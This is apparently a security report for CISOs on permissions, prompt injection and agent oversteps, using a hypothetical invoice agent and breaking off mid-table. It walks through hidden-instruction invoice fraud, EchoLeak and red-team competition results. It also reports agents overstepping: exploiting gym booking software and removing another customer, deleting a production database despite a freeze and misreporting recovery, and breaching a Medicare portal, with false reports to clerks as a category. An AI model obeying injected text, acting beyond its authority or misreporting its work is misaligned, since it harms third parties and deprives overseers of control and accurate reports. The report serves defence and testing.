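The assessor should list the agent's **effective access**, which is everything it can do through every connection, including rights it inherits from groups or gains through other agents. The list should come from the systems themselves. For example, the invoice agent's database account might belong to a group for the whole accounts department, and somebody might later give that group access to a folder of staff expense claims. The agent has no tool for opening the folder, so the model can't read it, but a thief with the agent's credentials could. The list therefore needs to cover everything the credentials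 allow, as well as what the tools can do.

Tools can also give an agent more power than their names suggest. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of an agent that summarises job applicants' CVs and has a general-purpose scripting tool, which could let it send sensitive data out of the company.

CISOs can compare an agent's access with its approved purpose. Nandakumara suggests writing down the three or four things an agent needs to do and limiting it to those. For the invoice agent, that list would rule out write access to bank details and unrestricted access to purchase orders.

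The assessor should also look at combinations of capabilities. Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against giving one agent sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, because an attacker could then use the agent to send the data out. The invoice agent has the first two but can't send email. If the finance director later asks for it to reply to suppliers, that apparently small change would give it all three and should prompt a new assessment.

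Testers should try forbidden actions at each control boundary. They must send forbidden tool calls with the agent's own credentials and also vary who makes the request, to check whether the agent will use its access for someone who lacks it (the "confused deputy" problem). At the manufacturer, a tester could log in as a clerk with limited rights, ask for the research department's orders and check whether the purchase-order system returned them. Trying to delete the agent's logs is another useful test.

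**A test should confirm that the company can withdraw an agent's access.** An agent may hold several working keys, so disabling its main account may not stop it. The tester could save a current token, ask the staff on duty to suspend the agent, and then try the token on every connected system. Any sub-agents should lose their access too. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend revoking credentials, suspending open sessions and blocking outgoing traffic at the same time. If someone has stolen a credential, the company must also replace any passwords or keys that the stolen one could have exposed. Vercel warned its customers that deleting their accounts would not make leaked secrets safe.

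Few CISOs seem confident that they could contain a compromised agent. In iTnews' *The death of standing privilege in the age of AI agents*, a vendor reports that 5% of the 200 CISOs it surveyed believed they could. The vendor benefits from pessimistic answers, and the survey measured only belief, so a company would learn more about its own readiness by running a drill.

### Do tight permissions make agents useless?

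The main objection to restricting agents is that they are valuable because they can find their own way through a task. An agent that has to stop whenever it needs something unexpected may save little work. In *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, Townsend (2026) describes security leaders as struggling to prevent harm from over-privileged agents. Nandakumara says that companies put off restrictions because nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow, and that they intend to tighten access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes."

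Scott's company, Immuta, accepts some delay. Its employees can build agents on an internal platform, but each agent must pass a review before publication, and each new connection needs approval. Rojas suggests that restrictions can also save work. He doubts that federal agencies have the staff to supervise every step, and would let agents work and report back under restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, insisted that a human must always be in the loop. Rojas's approach seems more practical for routine work, provided the restrictions rule out serious harm. An agent that can't release payments, for example, needs less supervision.

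The objection is stronger for open-ended work. An agent investigating a security alert may need systems that nobody could have listed in advance, so a fixed list would often stop it halfway. Temporary access is a reasonable compromise. The agencies recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. Someone still has to approve each request or write a rule for it, so this slows the agent down.

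None of these people gives figures for the work lost to tighter permissions, but a company can measure it. Suppose the manufacturer limits the invoice agent to the exact purchase order cited on each invoice. Of 300 invoices a day, 12 have a mistyped order number, and the agent used to find the right order by searching. Those 12 now go to a clerk, who spends five minutes on each, or an hour a day. If the manufacturer instead lets the agent search all orders from the supplier named on the invoice, the agent can match most of the 12. It still can't look up a competing supplier's prices, as long as the software outside the model checks which supplier sent the email.

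## Agents misled by instructions hidden in business data

Even if the manufacturer limits the invoice agent's access to what its task requires, the agent will still read whatever suppliers, and people posing as suppliers, send it. An attacker without a password could email instructions that get the agent to use its access on his behalf. This is called indirect prompt injection.

### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

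Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's own command separately from the form's contents, so the database treats the contents only as data. An LLM has no separate channel for data, so any part of the text it receives can affect what it writes next. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) adds that software can't check free-form language as strictly as it checks structured input, such as a date or an amount.

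Developers can put labels around outside text and train the model to ignore instructions in it. This makes attacks harder, but the model has only learned a tendency from examples, and some wordings will still get through. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a review of research on attacks against agents, concludes that such measures are not yet reliable and advises companies to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

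Telling the invoice agent to ignore every request in an email wouldn't work either, because acting on emails is its job. When the packaging supplier mentions a new telephone number, the agent should update the record. It has to work out which requests the sender is entitled to make, and it often can't do that from the text alone. Fraudsters also write to clerks because clerks face the same difficulty.

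### A hidden instruction on its way through the invoice agent

Suppose a fraudster gets hold of one of the packaging supplier's genuine invoices. He adds a passage in tiny, pale type, worded to look like accounts-payable procedure, and sends the altered copy to the manufacturer. The passage falsely states that a clerk has already verified a new bank account for this supplier.

| Step | What happens | What could stop it |
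|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Software extracts all the text in the attachment, including the passage a person would overlook | A filter that looks for hidden instructions |
| The model reads it | The model's output follows the passage instead of the company's rule about bank details | A more resistant model |
| The model writes a tool call | The supplier database accepts the new account number, because the agent's account may change that field | Removing the permission |
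| The agent drafts a payment | Its summary tells the clerk that the invoice matches the order | A clerk who checks the account number against another source |
| The finance manager releases the money | The fraudster receives €4,800 | A hold on first payments to a new account |

The altered record stays in the database, so the payment for the supplier's next genuine invoice would also go to the fraudster. A passage that influenced the agent's notes on the supplier could also affect later runs, even after someone deleted the email.

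### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office software, shows that such attacks can work on a widely used business product. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. Their own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), describes it as a way to steal data without the victim clicking on anything.

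The attacker only had to send an email. When an employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Instructions in the email caused Copilot to put sensitive information into a web address in its answer. The employee's software loaded that address automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. According to Reddy and Gujral, internal files and messages were at risk. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* also mentions the employee's earlier chats with Copilot.

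The attack got past three of Microsoft's defences. One was a filter for hidden instructions, which failed partly because the researchers had worded the email as if it were addressed to a person. The others were software that removed links from answers and a restriction on which sites Copilot's display could contact.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything, and both companies published details on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft said it knew of no customers attacked through the flaw. Victims would have had trouble noticing an attack, because the email could include an instruction for Copilot not to mention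 it, but Microsoft ran the service and was in a better position to look for one.

In Fortune, Goldman (2025) called EchoLeak the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Willison (2025) saw it as an extended version of attacks already found in a dozen products. They can both be right, since the earlier attacks Willison describes needed a click. He blames the combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out, which Rittenhouse and Johnson also warn against.

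An agent that can't send email may still be vulnerable to a leak like EchoLeak. If the screen where clerks read the invoice agent's summaries loads images from the internet, a misled agent could leak a supplier's prices by putting them in an image's address. The manufacturer can check this by placing a harmless test image in a summary and watching for a request to the outside server. A leak may also bypass the company's own monitoring. A related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025, sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's computers might have had no trace of it.

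### What an attack success rate depends on

Test reports usually summarise resistance to such attacks as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. This rate depends on the test as well as the model.

An attack's success rate depends most on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants the invoice agent to release a payment will fail every time, because the payment system blocks the call, but one who wants it to change a telephone number may often succeed, because the agent is supposed to make such changes. The agent's tools also limit which goals are possible. A patient attacker who studies the defences and rewrites the emails will do better than one who sends the same text from a published list. The success rate means little unless it comes with the number of attempts and a definition of what counts as one.

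### What two public competitions found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long competition that the company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for prizes totalling $171,800 by trying to make AI agents break the rules in 44 invented deployments. The agents were built on 22 different models and had simulated tools. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and could either type an attack into the chat or hide it in material the agent would read. Automated judges scored the results, and human experts reviewed appeals.

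Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model for every targeted behaviour. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These rates are per session, so they can't be compared with the 3.4%, which is per attempt.

The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks caused rule violations for 20% to 60% of behaviours, and with ten attempts they did so for nearly all behaviours on most models. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the results reflect the abilities of a well-prepared attacker rather than a beginner.

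*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition, held near the end of 2025, that tested only hidden instructions. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a fake marketing email causes the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out. The user relies on the agent's summary, much as the manufacturer's clerk relies on the invoice agent's.

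Participants carried out 8,648 successful attacks. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These figures depend heavily on which attempts are counted. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 3.2% of attempts. But participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attempts, usually after seeing the agent's response, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The requirement for concealment also lowers the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the criteria for the final message.

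Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-message attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which tool call to aim for. A fraudster wouldn't normally see the invoice agent's instructions. But a company loses money on a fraudulent payment whether or not the agent mentions it, so the rate without the concealment rule is more relevant to the manufacturer. The two competitions also don't show that models became safer during 2025, since they counted successes differently and used different scenarios.

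The models in that competition are no longer the newest. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by the AI developer Reflection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes tests on more recent models, including Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3. The attackers are 16 AI agents working in pairs rather than humans. The main measure is the share of scenarios in which no attack has succeeded after a given number of adaptive attempts, meaning attempts that build on earlier failures.

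A buyer learns more from this measure than from an average success rate. If an agent faces 40 scenarios with 150 attempts each and 60 attempts succeed, the average is 1%. Those 60 successes could all come from one scenario, in which case the agent resisted every attempt in the other 39 and the company has one weakness to fix, or they could be spread so that the agent failed once or twice in every scenario.

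### Repeated attempts

If each of an attacker's *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 2% per attempt, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 35th attempt and reaches about 64% (1 − 0.98^50) at the 50th.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
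|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 8.5% | 59% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The manufacturer receives about 6,000 invoices a month (20 working days), so 50 doctored ones would be less than 1% of the total. A model that resists 98% of attacks could still protect an inbox poorly if anyone can write to it.

The formula can overstate the risk, because attempts are often related. If an attacker keeps resending an email that the model reliably recognises as an attack, every copy will fail. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured this effect on a very small open model. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts was 99.6% when the prompts varied, close to what independence would predict, and 93.6% when the same prompt was resent. A company would use a much stronger model, so only the difference between the two figures is useful here. Clerks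 might also reduce the risk by noticing the first few odd invoices and blocking the sender.

Attackers can also succeed more often as they learn. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes generally rose in proportion to attempts, but for some models they rose faster for a while, possibly because participants had discovered a method they could reuse. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, at least half worked again. An attacker who reuses a text that has already worked therefore has a better than 0.5% chance of success.

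A fraudster could also rent the same model, build a rough copy of the invoice agent and practise on it in private. After hundreds of attempts there, he might send the manufacturer only one suspicious email. His copy would lack the manufacturer's instructions, so some attacks that worked on it would fail on the real agent. But attacks can work even on a different model. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

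### Three criticisms of published tests

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers published up to April 2026 and criticises how researchers evaluate agents' security. It mostly excludes tests by vendors and companies, so its criticisms apply to published research.

Most evaluations use a fixed set of attacks, whereas real attackers observe what the agent does and adjust. Adaptive tests usually make defences look worse. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks easily bypassed defences that had a reported attack success rate of 0%. Competitions largely avoid this problem when testing the model, because people revise their attacks as they go. But the participants weren't adapting to the manufacturer's own filter, so their results can't show how long it would withstand adaptive attacks.

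Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) that fixed tests also go out of date as attacks and software change. They recommend running the same task several times and reporting the worst result and how often serious failures occur, because an average can hide both.

Chu also objects that researchers test agents one at a time, even when the threat involves several. This hardly matters to the manufacturer while it has only one agent, but it would matter if the manufacturer added a second agent to answer suppliers' questions and let it write comments in the supplier records. A hostile email could lead the second agent to record a false comment, which the invoice agent would then read as internal information. Each agent might pass its own test, so the manufacturer would have to send a hostile email to the second agent and check what the invoice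 agent did.

The remaining criticism is that studies rarely report false positives, the legitimate cases that a defence blocks or flags. Chu gives the example of a filter that stops 95% of attacks but also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour, and calls it impractical. Suppose 6 of the manufacturer's 6,000 monthly invoices contain attacks, the filter catches 95% of them, and a clerk needs five minutes to check each alert.

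| Honest invoices flagged | False alarms a day | Clerks' time a day | Alerts that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 120 | 10 hours | 1 in 420 |
| 5% | 15 | 75 minutes | 1 in 54 |
| 1% | 3 | 15 minutes | 1 in 12 |

At 40%, the alarms would occupy more than one of the six clerks full-time and delay payments to honest suppliers. At 5%, the work is manageable, but a clerk who has dismissed 53 harmless alerts may well dismiss the real one too. The company would then lose much of the benefit of a filter that catches 95% of attacks.

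The filter may still be worth having at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the model follows 2% of hostile emails and the filter misses 5% of them, 0.1% of attempts succeed, and the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds falls from 64% to about 5%. This assumes that the two defences fail independently. An attacker who writes emails to get past the filter, as Aim Security's researchers did with Copilot, could remove most of that improvement. Any vendor that quotes a detection rate should also give the false-positive rate and say whether the attackers in its test knew about the filter.

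### A more resistant model or a more limited agent?

The manufacturer can choose a model that hidden instructions rarely mislead, or it can limit what a misled agent is able to do.

Choosing a more resistant model reduces the risk. In the later competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often on the most vulnerable model as on the most resistant. Resistance can also improve quickly between versions. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. A resistant model helps with every tool the agent uses, including those it needs to do its job. Database permissions can't establish whether a supplier's new telephone number is genuine, but a resistant model may at least disregard an attachment that poses as company procedure.

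But the company doesn't control the model's training and can't inspect the result. Even the lowest attack success rate in the competition was above zero. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that many models share a weakness. Adding a warning to the instructions may achieve very little. In the tests on the small open model, a warning reduced an attack's chance of success over ten attempts from 99.6% to 99.4%.

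Limits enforced outside the model still apply when the model is misled. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* also evaluated software that checks tool calls against fixed rules. In one configuration, an attacker's chance of success over ten attempts was 7.7%, or 23.1% if the model was already compromised. The manufacturer can reduce the attacker's chance further for one goal, changing bank details, by removing the agent's permission to change them, because the database would then reject every attempt.

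But limits outside the model can also have gaps. EchoLeak defeated two such limits, the removal of links and the restriction on outside sites, because each allowed a route that its designers had overlooked. Removing an ability entirely is generally safer than permitting it and trying to recognise misuse.

The manufacturer could also keep hostile text away from the model that has the tools. A separate model without tools could read each email and fill in a form with an order number, an amount and a date. Ordinary software would check the format of each entry before passing the form to the invoice agent. An attacker could still enter a false amount, but couldn't fit a paragraph of instructions into a field that accepts only digits. But unusual emails, such as one explaining a partial delivery, would have to go to a clerk.

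Chu recommends combining both approaches against hidden instructions: a model trained to separate instructions from data, a filter, isolated tools, and confirmation of irreversible actions. The manufacturer should first remove the agent's permission to change bank details, because that blocks the most damaging attack however often hidden instructions mislead the model. If a clerk also confirms new telephone numbers, the quality of the model would matter mostly for the remaining mistakes, such as a draft payment for cartons that never arrived, which the clerk could still catch.

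## Agents that overstep without an attacker

An agent oversteps when it exceeds its authority with no attacker involved. For example, the invoice agent oversteps if it changes a bank account number to fix a typing error that an honest supplier pointed out, even if the new number is right. Drafting a payment for the wrong amount is an error but not an overstep, because drafting payments is the agent's job.

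### Five kinds of overstep

| Kind | What the invoice agent might do | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake | Change the telephone number of another supplier with a similar name | The changed record doesn't match the email, and most reruns pick the right supplier |
| Misread instruction | Correct a mistyped digit in an account number, because its instructions mention only a "change" of bank details | Reruns repeat the action, and clearer wording stops it |
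| Shortcut that meets the stated goal but defeats its purpose | Match an invoice that has no valid order to an unrelated order for the same amount | After the cited order number returns nothing, the agent searches for any order with the right total |
| Knowing breach of a stated limit | Replace a closed bank account so that a payment can go through | The model's text restates the rule just before the tool call that breaks it |
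| False report | Tell the clerk that it compared the account numbers when it never opened the supplier record | The summary mentions a check that has no matching tool call |

Each kind of failure needs a different fix. Software that compares the sender's address with the supplier record would catch many plain mistakes, and clearer wording may prevent misreadings. To discourage shortcuts, the manufacturer could count "no valid order found" as a successful result, so that the agent can finish its task without one. A knowing breach is a reason to remove the permission. To guard against false reports, the clerk's screen could list completed checks from the system logs instead of the model's summary.

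One incident can involve several kinds. An agent that takes a shortcut may also report that it did the work properly.

### Why a log rarely shows intent

False reports are the easiest to establish, because an investigator only has to compare the agent's summary with its tool calls. Establishing the other kinds depends partly on knowing why the agent acted, and the log may not contain the reason.

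Some logs include the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. If a model writes "I'm not supposed to do this" and then does it, the note is weaker evidence than the same note from an employee, because a model's reasoning can omit things that influenced its action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an investigator can't assume that the reasoning is complete. Many providers also give customers only a summary of it.

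Asking the agent afterwards why it overstepped doesn't help much. The model generates a new answer from the conversation so far, and that answer may be plausible but untrue.

An agent sometimes breaks a rule that is no longer in the text it receives. When a session grows long, the software around the model often replaces earlier text with a summary, which may omit a limit that someone set earlier. An investigator should therefore recover the exact text that the model received just before the tool call that broke the rule, to check whether the agent disregarded the rule or no longer had it.

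The company can learn more by rerunning the case than by arguing about motives. Suppose the invoice agent replaces a closed bank account in 12 of 50 reruns. The company then repeats the test with the rule placed right before the email. If the number falls to zero, the agent had probably lost track of the rule. If it stays near 12, the written rule has little effect, and the company needs a control boundary. These results help the company choose a repair, but they don't show what the model "intended".

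### The gym booking

Andrew Bird, who heads AI at an Australian firm, wanted to automate his bookings for gym classes that fill up quickly. According to The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), he used the OpenClaw framework with Anthropic's Claude as the model. The gym's booking software didn't properly check what each user was allowed to do, and the agent found this weakness and used it to book classes well before reservations were supposed to open.

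Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether he could move up. The agent removed the person in first place, which moved him to third. The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* recounts that the agent told him it had been testing whether the software checked who was cancelling a reservation. When Bird told it to reverse the change, it said it couldn't put the other customer back. Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class* reports that Anthropic declined to comment and that the software company wouldn't discuss specific security matters, so the public account comes largely from Bird and his agent's messages.

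Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported the case on 10 August 2026. The next day the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice calling it an example of specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective through a shortcut or loophole that conflicts with the user's intention. The directorate stresses that Bird hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it.

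This reading is reasonable, but others are possible. Bird asked whether he could move up, and the agent may have removed the customer because it mistook his question for an order. If the agent's explanation was accurate, the customer lost a place because of a security test that nobody had requested. The published facts don't show which explanation is correct.

In the notice, the Australian Signals Directorate repeats its advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but most people would consider booking a gym class to be one. The risk came from the agent's access to other customers' reservations, which Bird had no obvious way to foresee. The notice also advises that a person review and approve what an agent does, particularly where it may affect outside services or other users. This advice fits the case better, because Bird could then have refused the removal. The gym's software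 could also have prevented it by allowing only the account that held a reservation to cancel it.

### A deleted database at SaaStr

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He posted about the project on X as he went, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied there, so both sides' versions of events are public.

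Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his approval. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent could still write to the production database, which held real records, and Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze.

On about the ninth day, the agent ran a command that wiped the database. Lemkin said this erased records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. In screenshots he posted, the agent wrote that it had violated his explicit instructions and had "panicked" when its queries returned no data. It also told him that he couldn't restore the database, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

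Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He said Replit kept backups, and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. It would also add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

The agent's admission is limited evidence of a knowing breach, because the agent wrote it after Lemkin had confronted it, and models learn from text in which people often panic. The log could confirm that the agent had received the freeze order and ran the command anyway, but not that it "panicked". The agent's claim about the backups may have been a false report or a mistake about how Replit works. Lemkin also wrote that the agent had earlier invented data and misreported test results, which would be false reports if the logs confirmed his account.

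Masad's remedy works whether an agent would have deleted the production database by mistake, through a misreading or in defiance of an order, because an agent with no access to the database can't delete it. A CISO can check that a coding agent lacks this access before it starts work, and can ask someone to restore a backup without the agent's help.

### The Medicare portal, from the owner's side

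An experimental AI agent that OpenAI was training and evaluating in June 2026 broke into a system belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The model didn't have the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. One of its tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, and it was supposed to use published statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

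Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government messages. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June, it found a way to make the server behind Medicare's statistics portal run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

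Nobody at Services Australia appears to have noticed the entry. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review that followed the company's Hugging Face incident, but waited another four weeks before telling the agency. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia's security team found the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep of the inbox. After the weekend the team began checking the claim, and the agency's CISO, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives an initial warning. On 15 September, 88 days after the entry, the team confirmed the flaw.

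The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. He called the breach "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

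The agency also received an incomplete account. In its email, OpenAI said the model had read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online quotes a fuller account from it, which includes credentials among the things the model retrieved. A security team that relied on the email might have left those passwords and keys in use. According to both accounts, the model didn't access individual patients' records.

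Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Albanese described the agent as having met blocks and refused to accept "no" for an answer, which makes it sound like a knowing breach. But the blocks were error messages from a website, and OpenAI hasn't published the exact instructions the model received. If they didn't tell it to stop when a site refused access, the case looks more like a shortcut. Either way, Services Australia had to find the flaw, work out what had left the server and replace any exposed credentials, as it would have after a criminal's attack.

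A CISO may therefore face this kind of incident without running any agents. The Medicare portal was an old system, and the minister responsible has since asked for its data to move to a better-protected platform. It would be sensible to test such forgotten public systems and have someone check the address for outside reports every day. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving unintended actions by its agents.

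### Measuring how reliably an agent works

Single incidents can't show how often an agent fails. The simplest measure is the completion rate, the share of runs that end with the right result. Testers should check the result in the company's records, not the agent's summary, or runs where the agent falsely claims success will count as successes.

An agent with a high completion rate can still be too unreliable for routine work. Testers can measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* runs of the same task. If each run has a 95% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.95^8, or about 66%.

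| Success rate per run | Chance of eight successes in a row | Failures expected in 300 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 30 |
| 95% | 66% | 15 |
| 99% | 92% | 3 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.3 |

The manufacturer's average supplier sends about three invoices a month. At 95%, roughly a third of its 2,000 suppliers would have had at least one invoice go wrong after eight invoices each, which would take a little under three months.

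Vendors sometimes quote pass@k instead, which is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. For the same agent over eight runs, it exceeds 99.9%. This figure is useful to a programmer who can try eight versions of some code and keep one that works, but it is useless for payments because the company can't pay a supplier eight times and keep only the correct payment.

Runs often aren't independent, since some tasks are harder than others. One agent might succeed 95% of the time on every invoice, while another always succeeds on ordinary invoices but always fails on credit notes, which make up 5% of the total. Both complete 95% of their work, but the average pass^8 is 66% for the first and 95% for the second. The manufacturer could make the second agent almost perfectly reliable by sending credit notes to a clerk.

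Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, in *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks. An agent using GPT-4o, now an old model, completed about 61% of the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so the agent must have handled some tasks consistently and failed at others most of the time.

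Testers need many more than *k* runs to estimate pass^k well. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the usual estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* runs. With 9 successes in 10 runs and *k* = 8, this is 9 divided by 45, or 20%. A tenth success would have raised the estimate to 100%, so an estimate from ten runs of one task is very unreliable. Averaging over many tasks makes the result more reliable.

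None of these measures would show that an agent exceeded its authority while completing a task. Bird's agent made the early bookings he wanted, so a tester who counted only completed tasks would have recorded a success. A company also needs an overstep rate, the number of tasks per thousand in which the agent took at least one action beyond its authority.

Suppose the manufacturer compares two invoice agents on 1,000 test invoices. The faster one completes 970 and oversteps in 6, while the cautious one completes 940 and oversteps in 1. At 6,000 invoices a month, the cautious agent would leave clerks 180 more invoices, or 15 hours' work at five minutes each, but would overstep about 6 times instead of 36. If an overstep can alter a supplier's record, the extra work is probably worthwhile. With so few oversteps in the test, though, chance could account for part of the difference. Even an agent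 with no oversteps in 1,000 independent tests could have a true rate of up to about 3 per thousand (at 95% confidence), or 18 a month.

The choice of test tasks also affects the measured rate of overstepping. In both Australian cases, the agent overstepped after the usual method failed to get what the user wanted. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 test invoices cite an order that doesn't exist, and the agent oversteps on 5 of those and nowhere else. Its overall rate is 5 per thousand, but its rate on invoices citing nonexistent orders is 100 per thousand. If a new ordering system introduced more bad order numbers, the agent would overstep more often even though it hadn't changed.

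### Security or quality management?

Companies already use quality management to measure how often a process goes wrong, look for the causes and correct them. The same approach suits many agent oversteps that involve no attacker. Because no adversary is adapting to the company's defences, the measured rate of oversteps should stay fairly steady until the model, the instructions or the work changes.

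The argument for treating oversteps as security failures is that they often do the same damage as attacks and need the same remedies. Either an agent's mistake or an attack can wipe a database, and in both cases the company needs restricted access, backups, and someone who can suspend the agent at night. One overstep in 10,000 tasks may be too many if it wipes the customer database, even though quality managers usually tolerate a low rate of defects.

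The right response depends partly on whether the company can reverse the action and whether it affects anyone outside the company. If the invoice agent files a note under the wrong supplier, a clerk can move it and nobody outside is affected, so a weekly count is enough. The removal from the gym's waiting list can't be reversed, and it affects someone outside the company. In the Medicare case, OpenAI can delete its copies of the files, but Services Australia can't be certain that nobody else has used the same flaw, and the system belonged to someone who had never agreed to take part. Actions like these call for a security response, starting with suspending the agent and telling the people affected.

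It can be hard to tell at the time whether an agent's action can be reversed. Lemkin's agent told him that the data was gone for good, and he could easily have believed it. Some actions can also be reversed only for a limited time. A clerk can correct a supplier's telephone number in seconds, but the correction comes too late if someone has already rung the wrong number to confirm new bank details. A company should therefore treat a serious overstep as irreversible until someone has restored the data.

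The tests work less well for deciding who should investigate. The insurer's agent harmed a customer when it recorded an occupied house as empty, so the mistake would count as a security matter, but only the policy staff could have recognised it. It is more practical for the business to judge whether the agent's results are right and track its overstep rate, and for security to take charge whenever an overstep is irreversible or reaches outsiders. At the manufacturer, a misfiled note would go into the weekly count, but the CISO's team would investigate a changed bank account number the same day, even if the new number turned out to be correct.

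## What makes a test realistic

A realistic test includes whatever in the deployment could change the result. If a test of the invoice agent leaves out invoices that cite nonexistent orders, it will understate how often the agent oversteps. An agent can also handle genuine-looking invoices well and still do damage once it has the company's permissions or three months of supplier emails in its notes, so the test needs to include those conditions too.

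### Eight parts of realism

Realism is easier to judge in parts, because a test can combine realistic data with unrealistic permissions. Suppose the manufacturer can choose between two tests. In the vendor's test, the agent processes 500 invented invoices in one afternoon on the vendor's demonstration system, and 50 of them contain hidden instructions from a published list. In the manufacturer's own test, the agent spends two weeks on a copy of the company's systems and processes 3,000 of last year's invoices. Two clerks check its drafts, and a tester sends doctored emails and rewrites the ones that fail.

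The table gives each part 0 if it is missing, 1 if it partly matches the deployment and 2 if it matches closely.

| Part | Vendor's test | Manufacturer's own test |
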